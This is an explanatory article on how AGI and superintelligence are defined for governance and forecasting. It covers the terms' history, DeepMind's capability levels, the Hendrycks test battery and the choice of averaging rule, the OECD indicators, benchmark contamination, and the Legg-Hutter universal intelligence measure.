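# Capability-based definitions of AGI and ASI for governance and forecasting

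## What AGI and ASI are, and what a usable definition must contain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, roughly human-level ability. Unlike a chess program, an AGI could do much of the mental work that people do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI whose ability exceeds the human level, across nearly all cognitive tasks on some definitions and by enough to defeat human authorities on others. Neither term has an agreed threshold, and a single document can use more than one. METR's *AGI*, a short 2025 overview by an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the common definition as a hypothetical system that equals or outperforms people across "the vast majority of cognitive tasks". For the rest of the document, METR uses a stricter definition that a system meeting the first could still fail. It requires AI to take over nearly all non-physical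 work and do it as well as an expert would, even on complicated projects that last for months.

Such differences mattered less while AGI was a research ambition. Since then, two large companies have made payments depend on AGI, and members of the US Congress have proposed prison sentences for building ASI. Someone therefore has to decide whether a particular system qualifies. Most definitions meant to make that decision possible are capability-based, meaning they define AGI and ASI by what a system can do, regardless of its internal workings, consciousness or intentions.

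### A short history of the terms

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud meant AI that would match or outdo the human brain "in complexity and speed", could gather general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a human intelligence in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. His examples included managing a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. He added that the systems need not copy the brain or be conscious. The wording reflects his worry that a general replacement for the human brain would remove a limit on the pace of weapons production, since people tire, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars.

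The term then arose a second time, apparently independently. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI under the provisional title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which Legg co-wrote, dates the term's spread among computer scientists to 2001. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. He had rejected "strong AI" partly because it oddly implied that existing systems such as the chess computer Deep Blue were weak, and partly because philosophers already used it for a claim about machine minds. He acknowledged that "Artificial General Intelligence" was flawed too, because no real intelligence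 is totally general and nobody has a totally clear idea what "intelligence" means.

Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, who says the term AGI caught on among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative for everyone else's work. The meaning also changed. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected a machine that could both read Shakespeare and grease a car. Mitchell says that as robots kept struggling with doorknobs and laundry, common definitions dropped physical tasks, and AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. These later definitions largely exclude the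 mine and factory work that Gubrud's included.

The term AGI entered commercial dealings in 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. On 29 September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have the Secretary of Energy set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the programme would examine the risk of approaching superintelligence, among other things. On 3 September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced a bill to prohibit ASI (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

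### Capability, mechanism, inner life and effect

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review of the field as it stood in 2023, collected 101 definitions across 69 terms for advanced AI. It sorts them by whether they emphasise the form of the system, the technical pathway to it, its impact on society, or particular critical capabilities. It lists about twenty wordings based on task performance for AGI, and seven for superintelligence. One AGI wording requires "almost all tasks that humans can solve", while another requires only a variety of tasks in a variety of contexts. A third requires a model of the world vastly more accurate than a human's in the domains that matter for competition over resources. One entry for superintelligence describes a machine that outwits people in almost every intellectual sphere, and another describes one that might be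 as far above us as we are above insects.

The definitions vary partly because they describe different kinds of thing. The first clause of Gubrud's definition, on the brain's complexity and speed, concerns mechanism. Morris and colleagues, who compared nine earlier definitions, think a definition need not specify mechanism, because today's language models perform well without learning as people do. Other definitions concern inner life. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" to mean the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine, so no panel of judges could apply this definition, though it may raise the more interesting question.

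Definitions by effect are easier to defend. "Transformative AI", for example, means AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and METR cites proposals to equate AGI with 10 per cent growth in world output or with $100 billion in profits. A government may well care more about such changes than about any system's test scores, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that systems that are not general at all can still do great harm. The difficulty is that growth depends on prices, regulation and public acceptance as well as on the technology, and statisticians can confirm it only afterwards. Morris and colleagues therefore separate potential from deployment, so that a system that can do a job counts as capable even if the law forbids anyone to use it for that job.

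Capability-based definitions also have a weakness, because testers cannot observe capability directly and must infer it from performance. When a person passes the bar exam, we assume they can do many other things, but Mitchell warns that the same score from a machine does not support the same assumption. For this reason, a system's mechanism may still become useful as evidence of its capability. Morris and colleagues allow that better tools for examining a model's internals could one day provide useful measures.

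### Six elements of an operational definition

An operational definition is precise enough that independent judges could test a system and agree on the verdict. That requires six elements, and "better than humans at most cognitive tasks" specifies almost none of them. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, identifies three that a nearly identical phrase leaves unstated: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. The other three are a rule for combining results, a threshold and a judge.

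A usable definition first needs a clear set of tasks. The word "cognitive" excludes lifting boxes but leaves doubtful cases, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed as a test for AGI. It is also unclear whether the tasks include only paid work, as in the OpenAI Charter, or also friendship and art, and whether learning a new skill counts as a task.

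A definition that compares AI with "humans" could mean the median adult, a trained practitioner, the best living expert or a whole institution. Few adults can translate a novel or write software, so a machine that does either passably does better than nearly all adults but may still do worse than most professionals. The Levels of AGI framework uses an unskilled human as the comparison for its "Emerging" level and adults with the relevant skill for every higher level.

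The aggregation rule turns many results into one verdict. In the invented example below, each score is the percentage of people in the group whom the system outperforms.

| Task | All adults | People who do it for a living |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a contract | 99 | 70 |
| Writing software | 99 | 80 |
| Translating a novel | 99 | 60 |
| Scheduling a conference | 60 | 40 |
| Following one client's case for a year | 20 | 10 |

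The system beats the typical working practitioner on three of the five tasks, which is "most". Its average is 52, which barely passes if the bar is 50. It fails badly if it must pass every task. The count also depends on how tasks are divided, because they have no natural unit. If the last row were split into remembering the facts, meeting the deadlines and revising the advice, and the system were weak at all three, the same system would pass only three tasks out of seven. Weighting tasks by hours worked or wages paid would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to defend the choice of weights.

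"Better than" does not specify a margin. If a system must outperform 90 per cent of people on most tasks, the system in the table passes when compared with all adults, with three scores of 99, but fails on every row when compared with practitioners. A definition must also specify reliability, because a program that beats a good accountant four times in five and invents figures the fifth time is not obviously better than the accountant. The missing margin is a bigger problem for superintelligence, since Nick Bostrom's well-known definition uses "greatly exceeds" without giving a number.

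Test conditions determine how much of a system's ability shows. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and effort that testers use to get a system's best performance. A model with web access, a calculator and a hundred attempts may succeed at a task it fails on one unaided try. A definition also needs to set conditions for the people being compared, such as how much time and preparation they get. Whether a system qualifies can also depend on cost. One definition of human-level AI in the Institute for Law & AI's appendix could mean either a machine that can reproduce human work at any price and speed or one cheap enough to replace the worker, and the two could arrive years apart.

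Finally, a usable definition must specify who decides whether it has been met. The dealings between OpenAI and Microsoft show how much can depend on this. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reports that, under their earlier contract, only OpenAI's board could declare AGI, and that doing so could have cut Microsoft off from future models. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, cites a press report that the two had also agreed on a financial test, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that those payments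 would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies had thus settled on a fixed date for the payments, despite strong incentives to make a definition work. Willison takes this to be the end of the AGI clause, which seems right.

Aguilera Briones recommends that anyone adopting a definition ask who wrote it, who benefits from a given verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the wording. An author's interest in the verdict does not make a criterion false, but it is relevant to whether the criterion is suitable as a public standard. The same paper uses six approaches to defining AGI to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, drawing on evidence from 2024 and 2025 sources. The claim qualified under one approach but not under three. Another approach could not settle it without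 evidence that AI was replacing workers, and the last does not allow yes-or-no verdicts. A single author chose and scored the approaches, so the exact tally deserves little weight. The disagreement is hard to dispute, though, and more test results would not remove it, because the approaches measure different things.

### Four purposes that pull apart

A definition's purpose determines how fully it must specify the six elements. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes definitions for building AI, studying it and regulating it. For forecasting and governing AGI and ASI, a slightly different division of purposes is more useful: shared vocabulary, forecasting, early warning and public verdict.

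"AGI" needs the least precise definition when it only names a topic or a company's stated goal. The Institute for Law & AI observes that people likewise discuss environmental policy sensibly without a settled boundary for "the environment". A forecaster needs much more precision, with written conditions that settle the question by a fixed date. Those conditions can be narrow and even a little arbitrary. A two-hour conversation with expert judges would do, provided that everyone agrees afterwards whether the machine passed and nobody takes the result to show more than the test measured.

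An early-warning rule and a public verdict need different cut-offs, even on the same test. An early-warning rule has to trigger before the danger arrives, so it must accept false alarms. A public verdict, meaning a ruling under a statute or contract that changes somebody's rights, has far less room for them. Let *p* be the probability, given the test results, that a system qualifies, *M* the harm from missing one that does, and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a missed warning is fifty times as harmful as a needless inspection, inspectors should act at a probability of about 2 per cent. If convicting an innocent developer is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go, a court should wait for about 91 per cent.

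The bill from Sanders and Casar bases a criminal offense on the kind of definition used for warnings. The summary from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines ASI to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. "A broad range" is a lower bar than the "vast majority" in METR's common definition of AGI, so a system could be superintelligent under the bill without being AGI under METR's definition. This breadth would be useful in a trigger for inspections, but it gives developers little help in knowing in advance whether a project is a crime.

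The legal scholar Jonas Schuett, cited by the Institute for Law & AI, says a good legal definition is neither too broad nor too narrow, and is also precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others add that developers should be able to tell before deployment, ideally before development, whether a model falls under it. These aims conflict, and precision alone can fail badly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed number of operations per second, and officials had to update the figure six times within a decade as ordinary machines overtook it. The Outer Space Treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", but the Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

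## Definitions by performance: capability levels and cognitive test batteries

An early-warning rule and a public verdict on whether AGI has been reached need different cut-offs, and a definition can supply several by dividing the path to AGI into levels. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the best-known set of levels in 2023. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead adapts the tests that psychologists use on people and adds up the results into a score on which 100 per cent means AGI. Both groups compare a system's performance on tasks with that of people, but they chose different people for the comparison and different rules for combining the results. Such choices can change whether a system counts as AGI. Among the approaches that Aguilera Briones compared, current systems qualified as AGI only under the performance-based one, and not under the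 psychometric one, which is built on human mental tests, or any of the others.

### Levels of performance and autonomy

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it works internally, and should not require the system to be deployed. It should measure both how many things the system can do and how well it does them. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical ones. The test tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even where other tasks would be easier to score. Finally, the definition should set out stages of progress toward AGI instead of a single endpoint, as the standard levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

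Morris and colleagues require a measure of performance as well as breadth, because a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong is not yet good enough for its breadth to count. This is their reply to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that models such as GPT-4 were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge range of tasks.

The resulting scale has six levels, each with a narrow and a general version. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

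| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online crowd work done by people |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
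| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues classed them as "Emerging AGI". They advised developers to publish a model's levels on different tasks in its documentation. The label "Emerging AGI" invites confusion because a company could truthfully apply it to a system that falls well short of what most people mean by AGI. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" best matches most earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's standard, outperforming humans at most economically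 valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

"Competent" is also more demanding than it sounds. The percentiles count only people who have the relevant skill, so a Competent AGI would match the median translator, programmer and tax adviser at once, which no individual could do. This comparison is easy to get wrong. "Levels of AGI" rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but the paper's own rule calls for a comparison with people who have learned to draw.

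A separate scale describes autonomy, meaning how much of a task people hand over to the AI. Its six levels are no AI, AI as a tool, AI as a consultant, AI as a collaborator, AI as an expert, and AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes more of these levels possible, but people still choose among them. A driving instructor, for example, may want a car with no automation even when self-driving cars are on sale. Morris and colleagues kept the scales apart because the risk depends on both. A very capable system that only answers questions raises different concerns from the same system acting alone. A regulator could therefore restrict how people use a system without first deciding whether it is AGI. The top autonomy level also depends on more than capability, because Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent acts as people intend without constant oversight and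 consults them when appropriate.

### The missing task list

Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, told Scientific American that people appreciate the levels as "a very practical, empirical definition". The thresholds are more precise than "human-level", but nobody can apply them without a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues did not settle which tasks belong on the list, what share of them a system must master, or whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They declined to propose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) because developing one was complex and needed contributions from many disciplines and organisations.

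"Levels of AGI" is slightly inconsistent about the share of tasks required. Its levels require a given performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which 51 per cent would satisfy. But it also predicts that the required share will turn out to be very high, though probably below 100 per cent, because individual people are generally intelligent and still fail at some tasks. A system that reached the skilled median on 60 per cent of tasks would be Competent AGI by the first standard but not the second.

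"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, instead of a fixed list. Testers can show that a system has not reached a given level by finding things that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system passes the great bulk of the tasks, including the new ones, and its remaining failures are so odd that they hardly matter, testers may treat it as having reached the level. This is a sensible way to do science, but it is much easier to show that a system has not reached a level than to confirm that it has. A contract or statute that relied on this method would also need to specify when testing should stop.

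Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, named ten substantially different tasks and agreed that completing at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests, including this list. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said after Astra's release that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said that he personally thought "we're there". Neither gave a definition or a test. The AGI Society concluded that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

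DeepMind has partly filled the gap in its own framework with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and Shane Legg. The paper divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each require several of the basic ones together. François Chollet's rival approach treats learning as the core of intelligence, whereas this framework treats it as one of the ten faculties.

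Under their protocol, evaluators first test the system on tasks aimed at each faculty, using private questions and a variety of formats. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a cognitive profile of ten percentiles.

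This changes the 2023 definition in two ways. First, systems are compared with one broad sample of people instead of a different group of skilled people for each task, which makes the test feasible but lowers the bar for skills that few people have. Second, the earlier requirement covered only "most" tasks, but now a weakness in any faculty can count against the system. Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind people on even one of the ten faculties clearly cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

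A typical adult could not meet that standard. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the human median on one or more faculties as having significant cognitive weaknesses. By definition, half of the sample falls below the median on any one faculty, so at least half falls below it on one or more. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The true figure would be higher, because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but most adults would still have a "weakness" by this measure. The framework does not include a profile at which a system becomes AGI, so its users must decide.

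They provide a list of abilities and a comparison class, but the tests are still being developed. They found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions.

### Testing for a well-educated adult

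Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most major intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together. It has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

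The battery covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, and divides each into narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, consists of induction (4 points), deduction (2), working out what other people believe (2), planning (1) and adaptation (1). One test of adaptation is a card-sorting game in which the player must infer the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The test of long-term memory storage includes questions about what the user discussed with the system the day before.

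| Ability (10 points each) | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
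| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) attributes most of the gain to GPT-5's support for images and audio, its mathematical ability and its capacity to take in much longer texts. Khoja also co-authored the definition. Both models scored zero on memory storage because developers froze them after training, so neither could retain anything lasting from its conversations. Both also lost points on retrieval for inventing facts. On a test of very specific questions, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30 per cent of them.

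In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but newer models score higher on other measures. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores about 162.5. The index has no reference score for an educated adult, so nobody can convert this rise into points on the AGI Score. Separate benchmarks suggest that capability profiles remain uneven. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, collected by the AGI Society, range from 97.6 per cent on the hardest level of a research mathematics test to 41.4 per cent on a test of automation tasks.

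In October 2025, Khoja forecast a 50 per cent chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI Score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. This prediction is much clearer than "AGI by 2030", but someone still has to score the later models to settle it.

The comparison with a well-educated adult is less direct than the definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered the whole battery, and that a college degree is not enough to reach it. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier attempts to measure progress toward AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Without test results from a sample of educated adults, GPT-5's score of 57 gives the share of points it earned but not its rank among people.

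Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight the ten abilities equally to give priority to breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Even with equal weights, an ability's influence on the score depends on how the battery divides cognition into separate abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities back to a list of 16 in the CHC literature, from which Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. That older list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability. If the battery combined them too and weighted the resulting nine abilities equally, GPT-5 would score 61 instead of 57 with the same answers.

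### What an average conceals

Suppose a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on a tenth, long-term memory storage. Its arithmetic mean is 90. Its geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the scores, is 0 because one score is 0. A rule that counts only the lowest score also gives it 0. With a pass mark of 80, the system would count as an AGI under the arithmetic mean but not under the other two rules.

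The next table shows the effect of raising the memory score while the other nine stay at 100. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then inverts the result, penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does.

| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
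| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, but a score just above zero lowers it surprisingly little. With a memory score of 10, the system gets 79, almost the same as a system that scores 80 on everything, even though a person with so little memory could not hold most jobs.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection with nearly the same example. They warn that a system with a score of 90 and no memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the components up. A high enough pass mark reduces the problem. With ten equally weighted abilities, a system can exceed 95 only if it earns more than half of the points for each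 one, so a system without memory could not fulfil Khoja's forecast.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposed changing the averaging rule. Fourati objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability compensate for failure in another, although reasoning depends on memory and learning depends on both. The proposed measure uses a family of averages, each calculated by raising every score to a power *p*, averaging the results and taking the *p*-th root. This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls without limit. The system's coherence score is the mean of these averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

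On the published scores, GPT-5 falls from 58 at *p* = 1 to 50 at *p* = 0.5 and 16 at *p* = 0, while GPT-4 falls from 27 to 16 to 0. (Fourati's 58 for GPT-5 is one point above the current total.) Both models score 0 at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1. Their coherence scores are 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4. Fourati also simulated a model identical to GPT-5 except for a memory storage score of 30. This change raises the arithmetic mean by only 3 points but, by the same formula, raises the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

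The exact figures need some caution. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be 0. It is 16 because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from collapsing. With a number a hundred times smaller, the result would be about 10. In the worked example above, the same substitution would raise the geometric mean from 0 to 25. The coherence score was meant to handle systems that fail completely at something, but for those systems it partly reflects an arbitrary constant.

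The result also depends on the stage at which evaluators apply the rule. Each of the ten ability scores is a total of narrower scores. When Fourati used a geometric mean within the abilities as well, GPT-5's reasoning score fell from 70 per cent to 19, and its auditory score fell from about 60 to nearly 0. Fourati concludes that even a coherence score of 24 is optimistic, but one could equally conclude that there is no natural point at which to stop making the measure stricter, since almost any ability contains some small skill that a system lacks. Fourati also notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, but this is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common unit. Fourati accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence and suggests reporting the arithmetic mean and the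 coherence score together.

No averaging rule suits every purpose. An employer handing over a whole job needs to know the system's weakest ability among those the job requires, while a safety inspector may care more about its strongest. Morris and colleagues note that a system could become dangerous by acquiring strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A rule that heavily penalizes weak abilities would give that system a low score and might delay an inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI and noting that such systems could arrive before AGI.

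### An intergovernmental scale

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, took the profile approach in its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025. It wrote them for officials who need to plan for AI's effects on education, work and regulation but have no time to interpret hundreds of benchmarks. The indicators are nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, described in words, and the fifth represents full human equivalence. The first ratings, which covered systems available in late 2024, put AI at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

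Unlike the DeepMind levels and the Hendrycks battery, the OECD indicators cover physical skills, through scales for manipulation and robotic intelligence. Including them makes sense for a labour ministry, since many jobs involve moving things. The OECD rates each ability separately and does not combine the ratings into a verdict on AGI, so a strong language score cannot hide weak manipulation. A legislature that wanted to use the indicators as a legal trigger would therefore have to choose which scales and levels count.

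### Whether human tests work on machines

Mitchell's warning about the bar exam also applies to intelligence tests, because a score may reveal much less about a machine than about a person. For this reason, Morris and colleagues advised researchers in 2023 to check whether psychological tests are suitable for AI before using them.

Khoja and Hiscott give an example of how a cognitive test designed for people can mislead when applied to AI models. Psychologists use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual patterns that each have a missing piece, to measure reasoning. AI models did worse than most humans when given the images, but when given the same problems as text, the top models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most humans. The image version seems to have measured the models' visual perception more than their reasoning, though it would measure reasoning in a person with normal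 vision.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes between using a score to describe how a system did on a test and using it to predict what the system will do elsewhere, which needs separate evidence. In research that the paper cites, ranking language models by their answers to human psychological questionnaires did not reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This shows that a test with a good record on people can mislead when given to a machine, but it does not refute the CHC battery, which tests ability rather than attitudes.

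Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so a definition has to start with them. They also argue that testing narrow abilities separately is an advantage, because it exposes "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model without lasting memory can reread a long transcript before every answer, and one that recalls facts unreliably can search the web, and both may look like memory to a user.

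This reply appears to conflict with the principle that a definition should ignore mechanism, because a system that correctly reports what its user said yesterday gives the same answer whether it remembered or reread. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a long enough test would detect the difference from performance alone. If developers make rereading efficient and reliable over months, the objection to it weakens. Burnell and colleagues set aside the mechanism of memory and propose to measure only how well a system keeps track of information over time. They do not count every workaround, however. They say that a system that searches the internet for a historical date demonstrates its ability to search, and that a fair comparison would give the human participants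 the same tools.

Statisticians can also check whether machines' test scores are structured like people's. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation in leading models' scores across a set of benchmarks, much as general intelligence accounts for a large part of the variation among people. This figure is not stable, however. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* reports that one factor explained 92 per cent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64 per cent after models that reason at length before answering arrived.

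A dominant factor suggests that one number can rank models reasonably well. It does not mean that any model has balanced abilities, because the method detects only differences between models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero on memory storage. If every model did, memory storage would add nothing to the variation, and the analysis would not reveal the largest gap in all of them.

Burnell and colleagues concede that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities with no human counterpart, such as perceiving the world through laser scanning. They also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real work. Until then, a low score on attention or metacognition is a reason to doubt a system, but its practical effect remains unknown.

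### Leaked questions and unstable answers

A benchmark loses much of its value once its questions and answers are on the internet, because developers may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Researchers call this contamination, and it can let a model recite solutions it could not have worked out. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes raise their scores by training on material very similar or identical to the test. They advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use new ones of the same kind. A model that has learned the skill should score about as well on these as on the originals.

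The battery's main protection is that it defines tasks instead of datasets. It describes each skill and gives examples. Passing an existing benchmark is usually necessary but not sufficient to demonstrate the skill. Anyone can test a system by hand with the best questions available at the time, so the definition should outlast any particular set of questions.

That flexibility is a weakness in a definition that is supposed to be operational. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different AGI Scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. This works well enough in a research debate, but in a contract dispute each side would hire its own grader, and a two-point difference between their scores could decide the case.

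Burnell and colleagues prefer private questions, with an independent third party auditing both the tasks and the results. Private questions are harder to leak, and a common set removes one source of disagreement between graders. But outsiders cannot judge whether a private test is fair, so a company that lost a licence over its result would have good reason to demand to see the questions. If it saw them, the evaluators would need a new set.

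Even a perfectly secret test can give unstable results, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every score to include an estimate of its uncertainty, and they note that results can vary wildly across repeated attempts at complex tasks. To address this, Google DeepMind introduced a benchmark in November 2026 that uses simple questions and checks whether a model still answers them correctly when testers repeat or slightly reword them (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*).

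## Definitions by the ability to learn new tasks

A model may score well on a test only because it has trained on similar questions, so some researchers define general intelligence as the ability to learn new skills. By this definition, a program that beats everyone at chess but could never learn draughts has very little intelligence, and a child who learns both games in an afternoon has much more.

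### The universal intelligence measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave this idea a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and measure it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions |
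| μ | An environment: a program that answers each action with an observation and a reward |
| Σ | The sum over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ |
| K(μ) | The length, in bits, of the shortest program that reproduces μ |

An environment could be a maze, a card game or a series of numbers to predict. The agent does not know in advance which environment it is in and has to work this out from what it observes, so the measure favours agents that learn. A chess program would earn a high reward in environments equivalent to chess and very little elsewhere.

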